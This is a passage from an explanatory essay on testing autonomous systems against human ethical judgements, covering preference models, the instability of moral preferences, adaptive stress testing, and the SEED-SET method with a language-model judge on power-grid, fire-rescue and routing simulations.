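To fit the model, we work backwards from the answers. If a judge prefers C to B in eight comparisons out of ten, the fraction inside Φ must be about 0.84, which makes the difference in utility 0.84 × 0.71, or about 0.6. With many different pairs, a program searches for the utilities that make the full set of answers most probable. It calculates that probability by multiplying the probabilities of the individual answers, which assumes that the errors are independent.

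A tester can also detect one way the model can be wrong. Apart from rounding, the 0.57 for B over A and the 0.85 for C over B add up to the 1.41 for C over A, so the first two rates determine the third. Under the model, someone who prefers B to A 71 percent of the time and C to B 80 percent of the time should prefer C to A 92 percent of the time. If the true rate is only 75 percent, no set of utilities will fit all three rates.

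The main alternative, the *Bradley–Terry* model, follows from the same reasoning if the errors have a Gumbel distribution, which is slightly lopsided, instead of a normal one (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2024, *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*). The chance of preferring *y* to *y*′ is then 1 / (1 + exp(−(*u*(*y*) − *u*(*y*′)))), with utility measured in units that absorb λ. The odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. For example, odds of 2.5 to 1 for B over A and about 4 to 1 for C over B give 10 to 1 for C over A, a chance of 0.91. The probit model gives 0.92, so a tester would need a great many answers to tell the two models apart.

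### Letting the utility take any smooth shape

Utilities for four plans do not give the utility of a fifth. Judges also cannot compare every pair of outcomes, since 4 outcomes make 6 pairs but 100 make 4,950. The model therefore has to predict *u* for outcomes that no judge has seen.

Many studies assume that *u* is a weighted sum of the metrics. If outage hours were the only metric that mattered, a weighted sum would give plan B an acceptability of 0.5, because its 12 hours are halfway between plan A's 20 and plan C's 4. The judge's answers imply 0.4, which a weighted sum of hours cannot reproduce.

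Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, avoid choosing a formula for *u*. A *Gaussian process* is a probability distribution over functions. It treats the utilities of any set of outcomes as jointly normal, and assumes that similar outcomes have similar utilities. A common choice for the correlation between the utilities of two outcomes is

*K*(*y*, *y*′) = exp(−(κ/2) × the sum of squared differences between their metrics).

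If outage hours are the only metric and κ is 1/64, the correlation is 0.99 for plans one hour apart, 0.61 for plans eight hours apart and 0.14 for plans sixteen hours apart. From evidence about plan A, we can therefore infer a lot about a plan with 19 outage hours but very little about plan C. The fitting procedure chooses κ and λ by searching for the values that make the recorded answers most probable. It can also use a separate κ for each metric. A value near zero means that the metric hardly affects the judge's answers.

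Fitting minimises the sum of two penalties. The first is the sum of −ln Φ over all the answers, and an answer adds more to it when it contradicts the utilities. When C's utility exceeds A's by 1, an answer in favour of C adds 0.08 and an answer in favour of A adds 2.5. The second penalty grows when similar outcomes receive very different utilities. Chu and Ghahramani prove that the total is convex, so a program that lowers it step by step cannot get stuck at a second-best solution.

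The method also accounts for uncertainty in its predictions, moving them closer to an even chance when there is less evidence. For a pair that nobody has judged, it adds the variance of the prediction to the variance of the judge's errors, so it divides the predicted difference in utility by a number larger than √2 λ. If the predicted difference is 0.6, as between C and B, and the prediction and the errors each have a variance of 2λ² = 0.5, the total variance is 1. The chance that the judge prefers the outcome with the higher predicted utility is then Φ(0.6) = 0.73 instead of 0.80.

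A smooth utility curve will blur a sharp step in a person's utility unless the judge compares many outcomes close to the step. For example, a resident might be content with anything under ten outage hours and angry about anything over. A single utility also rules out cycles, in which someone prefers B to A, C to B and A to C. Benavoli and Azzimonti describe models that allow cycles because they learn which of two options a person prefers without giving each option a utility. However, these models need much more data to learn the regularities that are built into a utility.

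### What the answers leave open

The chances in the table stay the same if we add 10 to every utility, or if we double both λ and every utility. The comparisons therefore don't determine the zero or the unit of the utility scale, so the 0 and 1 in the four-plan example are arbitrary.

The position of plan B at 0.4 depends on the judge's errors. As Benavoli and Azzimonti point out, if *u* represents a set of error-free preferences, so does any increasing transformation of *u*. If a judge always prefers C to B and B to A, the tester learns only the order of the plans, and B could be at 0.1 or 0.9. The model can place B more exactly only because the judge sometimes picks the worse plan, and does so more often when two plans are close in value. Anyone who uses the spacing between plans, for example to decide how much money an improvement from B to C is worth, relies on the model's assumption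 about how errors arise.

Comparisons also cannot establish whether any plan is good enough, because a judge who finds all the plans unacceptable can give the same answers as a judge who would accept any of them. For example, if the planner had produced only A, B and a plan with 40 outage hours, B would be the best plan and have an acceptability of 1, but its 12 outage hours would be just as hard to live with.

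To find out, the tester has to ask another kind of question, such as whether the residents would accept a given outcome. If a resident accepts every outcome with a utility above 0.7 and rejects every outcome below it, only plan C passes. The tester could also include a familiar outcome in the comparisons, such as last year's service in the district. That would show which plans improve on last year's service, but that service may have been unacceptable too.

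### Do people have a fixed utility?

Under the probit model, people can contradict themselves. With λ = 0.5, a judge who compares B and C on two occasions will give different answers 32 percent of the time (2 × 0.80 × 0.20). For A and C, the figure is 14 percent. A changed answer therefore does not prove that the judge's criterion changed. But if the errors are random and *u* is fixed, contradictions should be most common between outcomes of nearly equal utility, and should not become more common as the time between answers increases.

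Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this by showing participants two invented patients and asking which of them should receive the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 such questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the questions appeared in every session, with the patients and their features in a different order.

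In the larger of two studies, the 52 participants gave their own usual answer more than 99 percent of the time in clear cases, but departed from it 12 to 14 percent of the time in three contested cases. One contested case was a choice between a patient who would gain 10 years of life and had an elderly dependent, and a patient who would gain 20 years and had none. Someone who departs from their usual answer 14 percent of the time will give two different answers 24 percent of the time when asked the same question twice. Only five of the 52 participants never changed their answer to a repeated question.

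Haste does not seem to explain why participants sometimes departed from their usual choice. In the case just described, they took 13.7 seconds on average when they did so and 9.1 seconds when they kept to it. Their choices were less stable when a model fitted to all their answers gave the two patients similar priority, as the probit model predicts.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session. In the larger study, two models of the same person agreed on about 80 percent of all possible comparisons. Models of different people agreed almost as often, on 73 percent. Two models of a simulated participant who applied one fixed rule without error agreed on 89 percent. The researchers take the gap between 80 and 89 percent as evidence that people change how they decide. But real people with a fixed utility also make random errors, which alone would keep their agreement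 below 89 percent.

A larger study by Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), *Moral Change or Noise?*, gives better evidence of change. It put similar questions to 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated question 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the question. Models trained on different sessions from the same person agreed less when the sessions were further apart, which random errors cannot explain. The correlation was weak (−0.12), but the change was concentrated in some of the participants. In three of four tests on a group of 153 people with unstable answers and unstable models, a model trained on one session made more errors the later the answers it predicted. Its average error rate was 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the most stable group.

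Some participants also relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have grown tired, or they may have worked out what mattered to them. Their early answers are the better guide to what they value in the first case, and their later answers in the second. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot separate these explanations, because choices do not include people's reasons. The same problem would arise if a resident preferred plan B in March and plan C in April. A model that treats the two answers as random errors would rate the plans as nearly equal, though the resident may never have thought they were.

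Interviews give some of the missing reasons. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 people about the kidney question. During the interviews, four people changed their minds about whether a feature mattered. One of them first dismissed the hours a patient could work after the transplant, but later used them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Six people were unsure of their judgements, and some of these six said more information might change their minds.

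Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or other rules that a weighted sum cannot express. For one, having any dependents mattered but the number did not, because "the suffering is enormous in both situations". Others counted children only if the children or the patient were young. Most participants liked the idea of giving each feature a weight, but they could only say which weights were larger. A Gaussian process can handle a feature that matters only in combination with another, but it cannot help when a judge fills in missing facts differently each time, as some of the uncertain participants might have done.

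### When earlier answers determine the next question

These findings matter more if the tester uses early answers to decide what to ask next. Such *adaptive* questioning saves time when judges are scarce, because it skips pairs whose answer the model can already predict. But it also tends to select close calls, where people's answers are least stable.

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, tested adaptive methods of choosing questions on simulated judges whose true criterion the researchers knew. Most of the judges used a weighted sum of 3 to 15 features and answered between 5 and 50 questions. One adaptive method chose the pair for which its current model's prediction was least certain. The other, a Bayesian method using a Gaussian process, chose the pair whose answer was expected to be most informative. The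 researchers compared both with random questions by counting how many of 1,000 new comparisons each resulting model predicted correctly.

| Difficulty in the simulation | Adaptive questions compared with random ones |
|---|---|
| The criterion changes; five features | The Bayesian method recovered and was ahead again within about 20 questions, even after a complete change |
| The criterion changes after 20 or 30 questions; ten features | In many cases both methods were no better than random questions, or worse |
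| The judge uses if-then rules, combinations of features or facts that the model lacks | Adaptive questions helped if the mismatch was small, but made little difference if it was large |
| Each answer contains a random error | The Bayesian method stayed ahead, even with large errors |
| The weights themselves vary from one question to the next | There was almost no difference |

Adaptive questions always did better than random ones before the judge's criterion changed. Afterwards they could do worse, because the method kept choosing questions to suit the old criterion. Random questions do not depend on earlier answers, so they covered the new criterion as well as they had covered the old one.

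The human studies suggest that real judges have more than one of these difficulties at once. Their errors on close calls resemble the simulation's random errors, which the Bayesian method tolerates. The drift in some participants resembles the simulated changes in the criterion, although the simulated judges changed all at once and real people may change gradually. If the tester expects judges to settle down, Keswani and colleagues suggest ignoring the first few answers or giving recent answers more weight, but that would be a mistake with judges who are getting tired.

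### Answers made up on the spot

An unstable answer may also come from someone who has no preference. Ghafouri and colleagues make this argument about the human judgements that companies use to train language models, and it applies equally to judgements used in testing. Political scientists noticed in the 1960s that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same survey question months apart. Respondents often answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and the pattern of answers changes sharply when a survey offers "I don't know" as a choice.

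The paper distinguishes four kinds of answer. A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no opinion. A *constructed preference* is one the person forms while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. A *measurement artefact* comes from a fault in the procedure, such as a question the person misread. The fourth is a *genuine preference*, which may still be weak. A model such as the probit treats both constructed preferences and non-attitudes as a utility plus random error, even though only the former carry any information about a person's values.

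To tell them apart, Ghafouri and colleagues propose checking whether answers stay the same under conditions that should make no difference. For the grid, a tester could carry out the checks as follows:

- Ask a resident to compare B and C again after a week.
- Change the wording. Instead of 12 and 4 hours without power, describe the plans as supplying power for 99.86 and 99.95 percent of the year.
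- Swap the order in which the two plans appear.
- Include other pairs that raise the same issue, and see whether the resident takes the same side.

The paper applies checks of this kind to two existing sets of ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. In the first, PRISM, people rated chatbots' replies. The researchers found 44 cases where the same person rated an identical exchange at least 15 points differently, and classified 25 of these (57 percent) as non-attitudes. One person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. In the second, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were. When two requests had the same meaning but different wording, one rating in six differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

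The 57 percent is a share of the inconsistent cases only, so it does not mean that most answers are made up. The classification is also partly circular. The researchers separate non-attitudes from constructed preferences mainly by whether the content gives anybody a reason to have an opinion, and then find that inconsistent ratings of bland content are all non-attitudes. A choice between two plans for one's own district does give people a reason to have an opinion, so unstable answers from residents are more likely to be constructed preferences than non-attitudes. Both data sets consist of ratings, so they do not show how often people make up answers to comparisons.

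In PluriHarms, made-up answers did not average out across judges as random noise would. The less consistent half of the judges rated the requests about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half, and removing the most inconsistent judges changed the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing these judges improves a model trained on the ratings. Removing them would also exclude people whose views are real but still forming.

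A judge can pass all these checks and still answer a different question than the tester intended. One resident may take "acceptable" to mean no worse than the city's service, and another, safe for people on ventilators. Both can give the same answers whatever the week, wording or order, and only asking them what they mean by the word is likely to reveal the difference.

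## Choosing which situations to test

Residents can compare only outcomes that the tester has produced by running the planner in a scenario and simulating what happens. A detailed simulation may take hours, and most residents will answer no more than a few dozen questions. The tester therefore has to pick a small number of scenarios from a very large set.

### Why random testing wastes a small budget

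The simplest method is to draw scenarios at random. Suppose the planner treats the rural district unacceptably in one scenario out of 1,000, say when two particular lines fail during a cold spell. The chance that 100 random tests include such a scenario is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10 percent. For a 95 percent chance, the tester would need about 3,000 tests. *Finding Diverse Failure Scenarios in Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Stress Testing* describes the same problem in testing self-driving cars, where random sampling is an unguided search that wastes most of the computing time.

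Going through the scenarios systematically is no better, because there are too many. Parashar and colleagues describe each scenario in the larger of their two grid studies by 20 yes-or-no decisions about where to install equipment such as batteries, and 20 numerical limits on how that equipment supports the voltage. The yes-or-no decisions alone allow more than a million (2²⁰) combinations.

Random testing also wastes the judges' time. One random scenario may well produce 4 hours of rural outages and another 40, and the tester hardly needs to ask which the residents prefer.

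### Expected information gain

A tester can instead estimate how much each possible question would reveal. Information theory measures the uncertainty about an answer by its *entropy*. If a judge gives one answer with probability *p* and the other with probability 1 − *p*, the entropy in bits is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

This is 1 bit when both answers are equally likely and 0 when the answer is certain. However, an uncertain answer is not always an informative one. Some of the uncertainty may be noise, meaning random error that would remain even if the tester knew the judge's criterion perfectly. The *expected information gain* of a question leaves the noise out:

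expected information gain = entropy of the answer − average entropy of the answer if the tester knew the criterion.

Two judges show the difference. In both cases the tester has no idea which of two plans the judge will choose.

| What the tester knows about the judge | Uncertainty about the answer | Noise | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge is indifferent between the plans | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
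| The judge holds one of two firm views, each equally likely, and will choose one plan 98% of the time under one view and 2% under the other | 1 bit | 0.14 bits | 0.86 bits |

The indifferent judge answers at random, so the tester learns nothing from the answer. The other judge's answer almost settles which view that judge holds. Before the question, the tester has 1 bit of uncertainty about the view. Afterwards, one view has a probability of 98 percent, which leaves 0.14 bits. The reduction is again 0.86 bits, because an answer always gives as much information about the view as the view gives about the answer.

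This equality is useful because a Gaussian process leaves a whole function uncertain, and the entropy of a function is hard even to define. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, therefore calculate the gain from the entropy of the yes-or-no answer. Their approximate formula for the probit model gives the gains below. Both the predicted difference in utility and its standard deviation are in units of √2 λ, the standard deviation of the judge's errors in a comparison.

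| Predicted difference in utility | Standard deviation of the prediction | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 bits |
| 0 | 1 | 0.28 bits |
| 0 | 3 | 0.67 bits |
| 2 | 1 | 0.12 bits |

A close call is therefore worth asking about only if the model's estimates of the utilities are uncertain. Houlsby and colleagues describe some methods that ignore the noise and get stuck on questions close to the boundary between two answers, or on questions with very noisy answers. In the four-plan example, such a method could keep asking about plans A and D, which are equally acceptable, even though the answers would be random and provide no new information. The Bayesian method that handled random errors well in the simulations by Keswani and colleagues uses the formula that subtracts the noise.

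The formula accounts for only the next question. Finding the best series of questions is computationally intractable in general, but Houlsby and colleagues cite proofs that choosing one question at a time can do nearly as well.

### Adaptive stress testing

Information gain gives information about a disaster no more weight than information about something trivial. A tester who mainly wants to find failures can search for them directly with *adaptive stress testing*, which looks for the most likely way a system can fail. The tester begins by defining what counts as a failure. Researchers first used the method on software that prevents aircraft collisions, and they defined a failure as two planes passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. A learning algorithm then controls everything in the simulation that would otherwise happen by chance, and searches for the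 most probable series of events that causes a failure.

In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) score each attempt with penalties. Each step gets a larger penalty the less probable its event is. Reaching a failure adds no further penalty, and running out of time without one adds a very large penalty. If the penalty for each step is the negative logarithm of its probability, the penalties add up to the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence, so the failure with the smallest total penalty is the most likely one. Suppose that the rural district could lose power through a line fault with a probability of 0.1 followed by a cold night with a probability of 0.2, or through a freak storm with a probability of 0.01. The first sequence has a probability of 0.02, so the search should choose it.

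Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the method to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 miles per hour. The search algorithm controlled the pedestrians' movements and the errors in the car's sensors. The driving model ignored anyone who had not yet stepped onto the road, and the search used this weakness to produce collisions. The researchers deliberately tested an unsafe driving model, so the study shows that the search works but does not measure how safe real cars are.

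Finding the most likely failure puts an upper limit on the probability of any other single failure, but not on the total chance that the system fails. A hundred different failures with a probability of 0.1 percent each could add up to 10 percent. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer also warn that the search may settle on a failure that is not the most likely one, and that it needs accurate models of everyone in the scenario. The crossing study assumed that pedestrians, on average, neither speed up nor turn.

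*Using Adaptive Stress Testing to Identify Paths to Ethical Dilemmas* (Reuel, Koren and colleagues, 2022) applies the method to ethics. The aim is to avoid dilemmas rather than solve them. According to the slides for the paper, the tester writes a set of ethical rules, such as "don't harm humans", and any action that breaks a rule is unethical. The system is in a dilemma when every available action breaks at least one rule. The search treats a dilemma as the failure and finds the most likely paths to one. For the grid, the rules might forbid cutting power to a home with a ventilator and forbid overloading a line. The search would look for the most likely chain of events that forces the operator to do one or the other.

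The slides list well-defined rules as a requirement, but an unspecified criterion has none. This search would also miss bad behaviour that involves no dilemma, such as a planner neglecting the rural district when it could easily have served it. The method does not yet account for the later effects of a decision.

### Alternating between questions and experiments

When nobody can write the rules down, the tester has to learn what the judge wants during the search. *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* (Lin, Astudillo and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for this. *Bayesian optimisation* looks for the best settings of a system that takes a lot of time or money to test. It fits a surrogate model to the results so far and uses that model to choose the next experiment. Lin and colleagues add a second model for the judge's utility and alternate between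 two stages. In the *preference exploration* stage, the judge compares pairs of outcomes. In the experimentation stage, the tester runs a batch of experiments that the two models together predict are likely to improve on the best outcome so far.

The judge can answer questions before an experiment finishes, because the questions may concern hypothetical outcomes. But those outcomes need to be realistic. Residents might love a plan that costs $35 million and causes no outages, but knowing this is useless if no such plan exists. One of the paper's methods therefore draws a plausible version of the system from the surrogate model and limits the questions to outcomes that this version could produce.

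Lin and colleagues value a question by how much its answer should improve the final choice, which can differ greatly from its information gain. Suppose a tester must recommend one of two plans, and the judge is equally likely to hold either of two firm views. The first plan has a utility of 1 under one view and 0 under the other, and the second plan has the reverse. Without asking, the tester can expect a utility of 0.5. After an answer that is right 98 percent of the time, the tester can expect 0.98, so the question is worth 0.48. If a third plan is better than both under either view, the same question still yields 0.86 bits of information but is worth nothing, because the tester will recommend the third plan anyway.

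This is the right standard for someone designing a grid, but a tester wants to know how the planner treats the district in a difficult year, and can learn little about that from the planner's best plan.

### How SEED-SET works

SEED-SET uses the same two kinds of model as Lin and colleagues, but a single rule chooses every test, with no separate stages. Parashar and colleagues call the models the objective and the subjective Gaussian process. The plainer names "outcome model" and "preference model" come from *How do you test if an autonomous system is ethical?*, the project's online walkthrough. The method has six steps:

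1. The tester fixes the settings that describe a scenario, the objective metrics, and the judge.
2. The tester runs some random scenarios, and the judge compares their outcomes. The grid studies began with 10 random comparisons.
3. A program fits the outcome model, which predicts the metrics from the settings of a scenario.
4. The program fits the preference model, which predicts latent utility from the metrics. It learns from the comparisons through the probit model.
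5. Using both models, the program scores possible pairs of scenarios and picks the pair with the highest score.
6. The tester runs the system in both scenarios, and the judge says which outcome is better. The program adds the results to its data and returns to step 3, until the budget runs out.

The judge is a language model in nearly all of the published experiments, but a person could replace it without changing the other steps.

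A simpler method would use one model to predict utility directly from the settings. In the larger grid study, that model would have to learn how 40 settings affect the judge's answers, and each answer is only a "1" or a "2". SEED-SET's preference model has four inputs: voltage fairness, cost, coverage of underserved areas and resilience. The outcome model still has 40 inputs, but each run of the simulator gives it four numbers to learn from. With separate models, a tester could also keep the outcome model when the judge changes, since the cost of a plan does not depend on who is judging it.

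An ordinary Gaussian process becomes slow as data accumulates, because computing time grows with the cube of the number of observations *n*. SEED-SET uses an approximation that summarises the data with *m* representative points, so computing time grows with *n* × *m*². With 10,000 observations and 100 points, that means 10⁸ units of work instead of 10¹². Parashar and colleagues say the method can handle tens of thousands of observations. In most ethical tests, the judges would tire long before reaching that number.

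The score in step 5 is the core of the method. In slightly simplified notation, the score of a pair of scenarios *x* is

*V*(*x*) = *I*(*g*; *y*) + E[*I*(*h*; *z*) + *h*(*y*)],

where *g* is the outcome model, *h* is the preference model, *y* stands for the outcomes and *z* for the judge's response to them. The score has three parts:

- *Outcome information*, *I*(*g*; *y*), is the expected information gain about how the system behaves. It is high for scenarios whose results the outcome model cannot predict well.
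- *Preference information*, *I*(*h*; *z*), is the expected information gain about the judge's criterion.
- *Expected utility*, *h*(*y*), is how much the judge should like the outcomes, according to the preference model.

The tester has not yet run the scenarios, so the E stands for an average over the outcomes that are plausible under the outcome model. Averaging keeps the search from choosing questions about outcomes the system is unlikely to produce.

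The walkthrough calculates outcome information for each metric as ½ log(1 + σ²/η²), where σ is the standard deviation of the model's prediction and η is the standard deviation of the random measurement error. If σ is 3 hours for rural outage hours and η is 1 hour, a run provides ½ log₂ 10, or about 1.7 bits. If σ is only 1 hour, a run provides 0.5 bits.

### The three assumptions

SEED-SET uses its results to choose the next test, so if one of its three assumptions is false, this affects which tests it runs as well as the conclusions.

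**The system and the range of scenarios stay fixed.** If the developer updates the planner halfway through, the outcome model will mix the results of two planners. Its estimated uncertainty may be very low for scenarios tested only on the old version, so the search will be unlikely to test them again.

The search relies on the judge answering truthfully and having a fixed criterion. If the criterion changes, the search keeps using the old one, as in the simulations by Keswani and colleagues.

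**This approach assumes that the tester knows and can measure every relevant metric.** If the outcome vector omits rural outage hours, the search does not target scenarios with long outages, and the tester may never see the cases that would reveal the omission. Parashar and colleagues acknowledge that testing can be inaccurate when the list of metrics is incomplete.

### Adding bits to utility

Two parts of the score are amounts of information, and the third is a utility. Adding them is like adding kilometres to kilograms, because the result depends on the units. Because the unit of utility is arbitrary, a tester can multiply every utility and λ by 10 without changing any prediction about the judge. The choice of the next test can change completely, as these invented figures show:

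| Pair of scenarios | Outcome information | Preference information | Expected utility | Score | Score with utilities × 10 | Score with utility subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, with good outcomes | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 9.2 | −0.7 |
| Unfamiliar, with middling outcomes | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| Fairly unfamiliar, with bad outcomes | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

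The rule selects the unfamiliar scenarios with the original utilities, but after the multiplication it selects the familiar ones, from which the tester would learn very little.

A unit of utility fixed by convention is still arbitrary. Houlsby and colleagues, for example, scale utility so that √2 λ equals 1. Under this convention, plan C is 1.4 units better than plan A if the judge's λ is 0.5, and 14 units better if λ is 0.05. With the more consistent judge, expected utility would dominate the score, and the tester would explore less of the planner's behaviour for no good reason.

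Preference information is also limited to one bit per answer, because each answer is either "1" or "2", whereas outcome information has no upper limit and grows with the number of metrics. Suppose there are four metrics, and the model's prediction errors are ten times the measurement error in one scenario and equal to it in another. The first scenario then provides about 11 more bits of outcome information, which no difference in preference information could outweigh.

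SEED-SET in effect uses a weight of 1 for everything. *Pragmatic Curiosity* (Li, Parashar and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by several of the same researchers, adds an explicit weight to the rule for each kind of information and describes it as an exchange rate between knowledge and the goal. The best fixed weight depended heavily on the task. It was 0.1, 0 and 5 in three simulated monitoring tasks with known goals, such as locating a chemical leak.

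Li and colleagues also propose adjusting the weight during the test. Their procedure first estimates the expected regret (shortfall from the goal) per bit of information among the available tests, then lowers the weight as uncertainty falls. Multiplying every regret by 10 also multiplies the estimate by 10, so the arbitrary choice of unit largely stops mattering. Across the settings they tried, 44 percent of the adjusted versions came within 5 percent of the best result for their task, compared with 20 percent of the fixed-weight versions. But they used fixed weights in the experiments where the judge's preferences were unknown, which are closest to ethical testing.

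One of those experiments, on allocating energy, suggests that preference information is an important part of the rule. Choosing tests by expected utility alone ended with an average best preference value of −2.0. Adding preference information raised it to 5.9, and adding outcome information as well made almost no difference. In a separate comparison with methods that alternate between stages, as Lin and colleagues do, the single rule had the highest final average value. However, one staged method improved faster early on and did better over the whole test, which would matter to a tester whose budget might be cut.

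*Curiosity is Knowledge* (Li, Parashar and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, proves that a rule of this type needs a minimum weight on information for its guarantees to hold. The weight must be at least as large as the smallest ratio of expected regret to expected information gain among the possible tests. If the test with the smallest ratio has an expected regret of 0.6 and an expected gain of 0.2 bits, the weight must be at least 3. Given some further conditions, the tester's beliefs then converge on the truth and the total regret stays within a known bound. Doubling the weight, however, doubles the number of tests that the theorem requires for a given accuracy. The theorems apply to a rule with one layer of learning, so they do not directly cover SEED-SET, but they give a reason to doubt that a weight of 1 is always enough.

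### Searching for failures instead of successes

The score rises with expected utility, so the search moves towards outcomes that the judge prefers. In the grid study, Parashar and colleagues told the language model to prefer better coverage of underserved areas, and lower cost when coverage was nearly equal. The search therefore collects arrangements that serve those areas well. This helps someone designing a grid, but a tester who wants to know when those areas are served badly will see few relevant cases.

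To find failures, the tester has to reverse the preference. One way is to subtract expected utility instead of adding it. In the last column of the table above, the rule then chooses the scenarios with bad outcomes. The other way is to ask the judge for the worse outcome. Parashar and colleagues do this in their fire-rescue study, where they instruct the judge that "a more difficult scenario is more preferred" and define difficulty as more damage. In their routing study, they also ask for the scenarios that put the most stress on the route planner. Reversing the preference changes neither kind of information, because an answer is equally informative whichever outcome the judge has to name.

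According to the walkthrough, SEED-SET finds the scenarios most likely to reveal ethical failures, as judged by a stakeholder's values. That description fits the reversed searches much better than the grid study. Readers of the results need to know which instruction the judge received, because a high preference score may mean that the system did well or badly.

A reversed search finds the worst outcomes, but these are not always the system's fault. An ice storm that brings down every line will leave the district without power under any planner. One remedy is to compare each outcome with the best one available in the same scenario, as Akintunde and colleagues do with the car that blocks an ambulance. The worst outcomes may also be acceptable. The search will return the least good cases even if the planner always behaves well, so somebody has to decide whether these are failures.

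### Why the share of failures is not a failure rate

Suppose that the planner will face ordinary days 95 percent of the time and storms 5 percent of the time. It treats the district unacceptably on 1 percent of ordinary days and in 40 percent of storms. Its failure rate in use is

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 40% ≈ 3%.

A reversed search soon finds that storms produce the worst outcomes. If it runs 80 of its 100 tests on storms, the tester can expect about 32 failures. A search for preferred outcomes might run 99 tests on ordinary days and find only one failure. The same planner fails about 32 percent of the tests in one search and 1 percent in the other, and neither figure is close to 3 percent. More tests will not help, because the search will keep favouring the same kinds of scenario. The walkthrough describes this concentration as the purpose of the method.

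A tester can correct for the imbalance if the tests within each kind of weather are chosen at random, by calculating separate failure rates for storms and ordinary days and weighting them by how often each occurs. But SEED-SET always takes the pair with the highest score. Even within one kind of weather, it favours some scenarios and gives many no chance of selection, so the tester has no selection probabilities with which to correct the result.

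Estimating the failure rate requires a separate random sample. The tester could draw, say, 100 days from the region's records of weather, demand and line faults, and adjust them for expected changes. The tester should fix this list without looking at the search results. The judges would then say whether each outcome is acceptable, since comparisons alone cannot show that.

Such a sample gives only a rough estimate unless it is large. If the planner fails on 3 of the 100 days, the 95 percent confidence interval for its failure rate runs from about 1 to 8.5 percent. If it fails on none, the tester can rule out only rates above about 3 percent, because a planner that failed on 3 percent of days would still have about a 5 percent chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of passing all 100 tests. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 tests without a failure. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025)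 treats the two kinds of test as complementary for cars, because general testing is necessary and tests of critical scenarios look for the defects it misses. A tester with 200 runs might use half to search for possible failures and half as a random sample to estimate how often failures occur.

The surrogate models can give an estimate with less computation, since they can predict the acceptability of thousands of random days without running the planner. But their predictions are least reliable for days unlike those the search has tested. The judge's comparisons have a similar weakness. Keswani and colleagues point to evidence that data collected adaptively is tied to the model used to choose it, and may work poorly for another model. A tester who later wants to replace the Gaussian process with if-then rules may find that the judge never made the comparisons needed to fit those rules. The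 tester can check for both problems by leaving some random runs and random comparisons out of the fitting and measuring how well the models predict them.

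## What experiments on power grids, fire rescue and routing showed

Parashar and colleagues tried SEED-SET on simulations of a power grid, a firefighting drone and a city route planner. In all three, OpenAI's language model GPT-4o was the judge, following a written instruction.

### The three studies

The grid study used two standard electrical engineering networks, one with 5 *buses* (the points where lines, generators and customers connect) and one with 30. The search varied the equipment on the network, and a program calculated the resulting power flow. In the fire study, the search placed houses, a petrol station, a museum and trees in an area surveyed by a drone. For each building, the drone decided whether to spray a chemical retardant or keep exploring. In the routing study, the search chose the start and destination of a trip, and the planner found a route that accounted for schools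 and pedestrian traffic.

| | Power grid | Fire rescue | Routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings the search varied | 10 (5 buses) or 40 (30 buses) | 30, of which 9 affect the outcomes | Start and destination |
| Outcomes | Voltage fairness, cost, priority, resilience | Chemical damage, fire damage, spread factor | Exposure, length |
| Instruction to the judge | Prefer higher priority, but lower cost if the priorities are within 0.5 | Prefer a high spread factor and high chemical damage | Prefer high exposure and long routes |
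| Preference score | priority − 0.5 × cost | chemical damage + spread factor | exposure + length |

*Priority* measures how well a plan serves underserved or rural buses. The *spread factor* is higher when buildings stand closer together, because fire can jump between them. *Exposure*, which the paper calls cost, adds up the points along a route and gives more weight to those near schools and pedestrians.

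Parashar and colleagues used the *preference score* in the last row to compare search methods. Because the judge's comparisons do not show how good a scenario is, they wrote a formula for each study that was meant to give higher scores to scenarios closer to what they had told the judge to prefer. SEED-SET itself learned only from the judge's answers.

Each method was run five times with different random seeds, and the plots show the average score with a band of one standard deviation on either side. A 95 percent confidence interval for the average would be wider than that band, because with five runs it extends about 1.24 standard deviations each way. The runs show how much luck affects a search on one network with one instruction, but not whether the results would hold on another network.

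### Comparison with other methods

Parashar and colleagues report that SEED-SET generated up to twice as many "optimal" test cases as the other methods and covered large search spaces 1.25 times as well. MIT News reported the first figure as "more than twice as many". According to the project's walkthrough, *How do you test if an autonomous system is ethical?*, a test case is optimal if its preference score is in the top tenth. If that means the top tenth of randomly drawn scenarios, about 10 of every 100 random tests would be optimal, and a method that doubled this rate would find 20.

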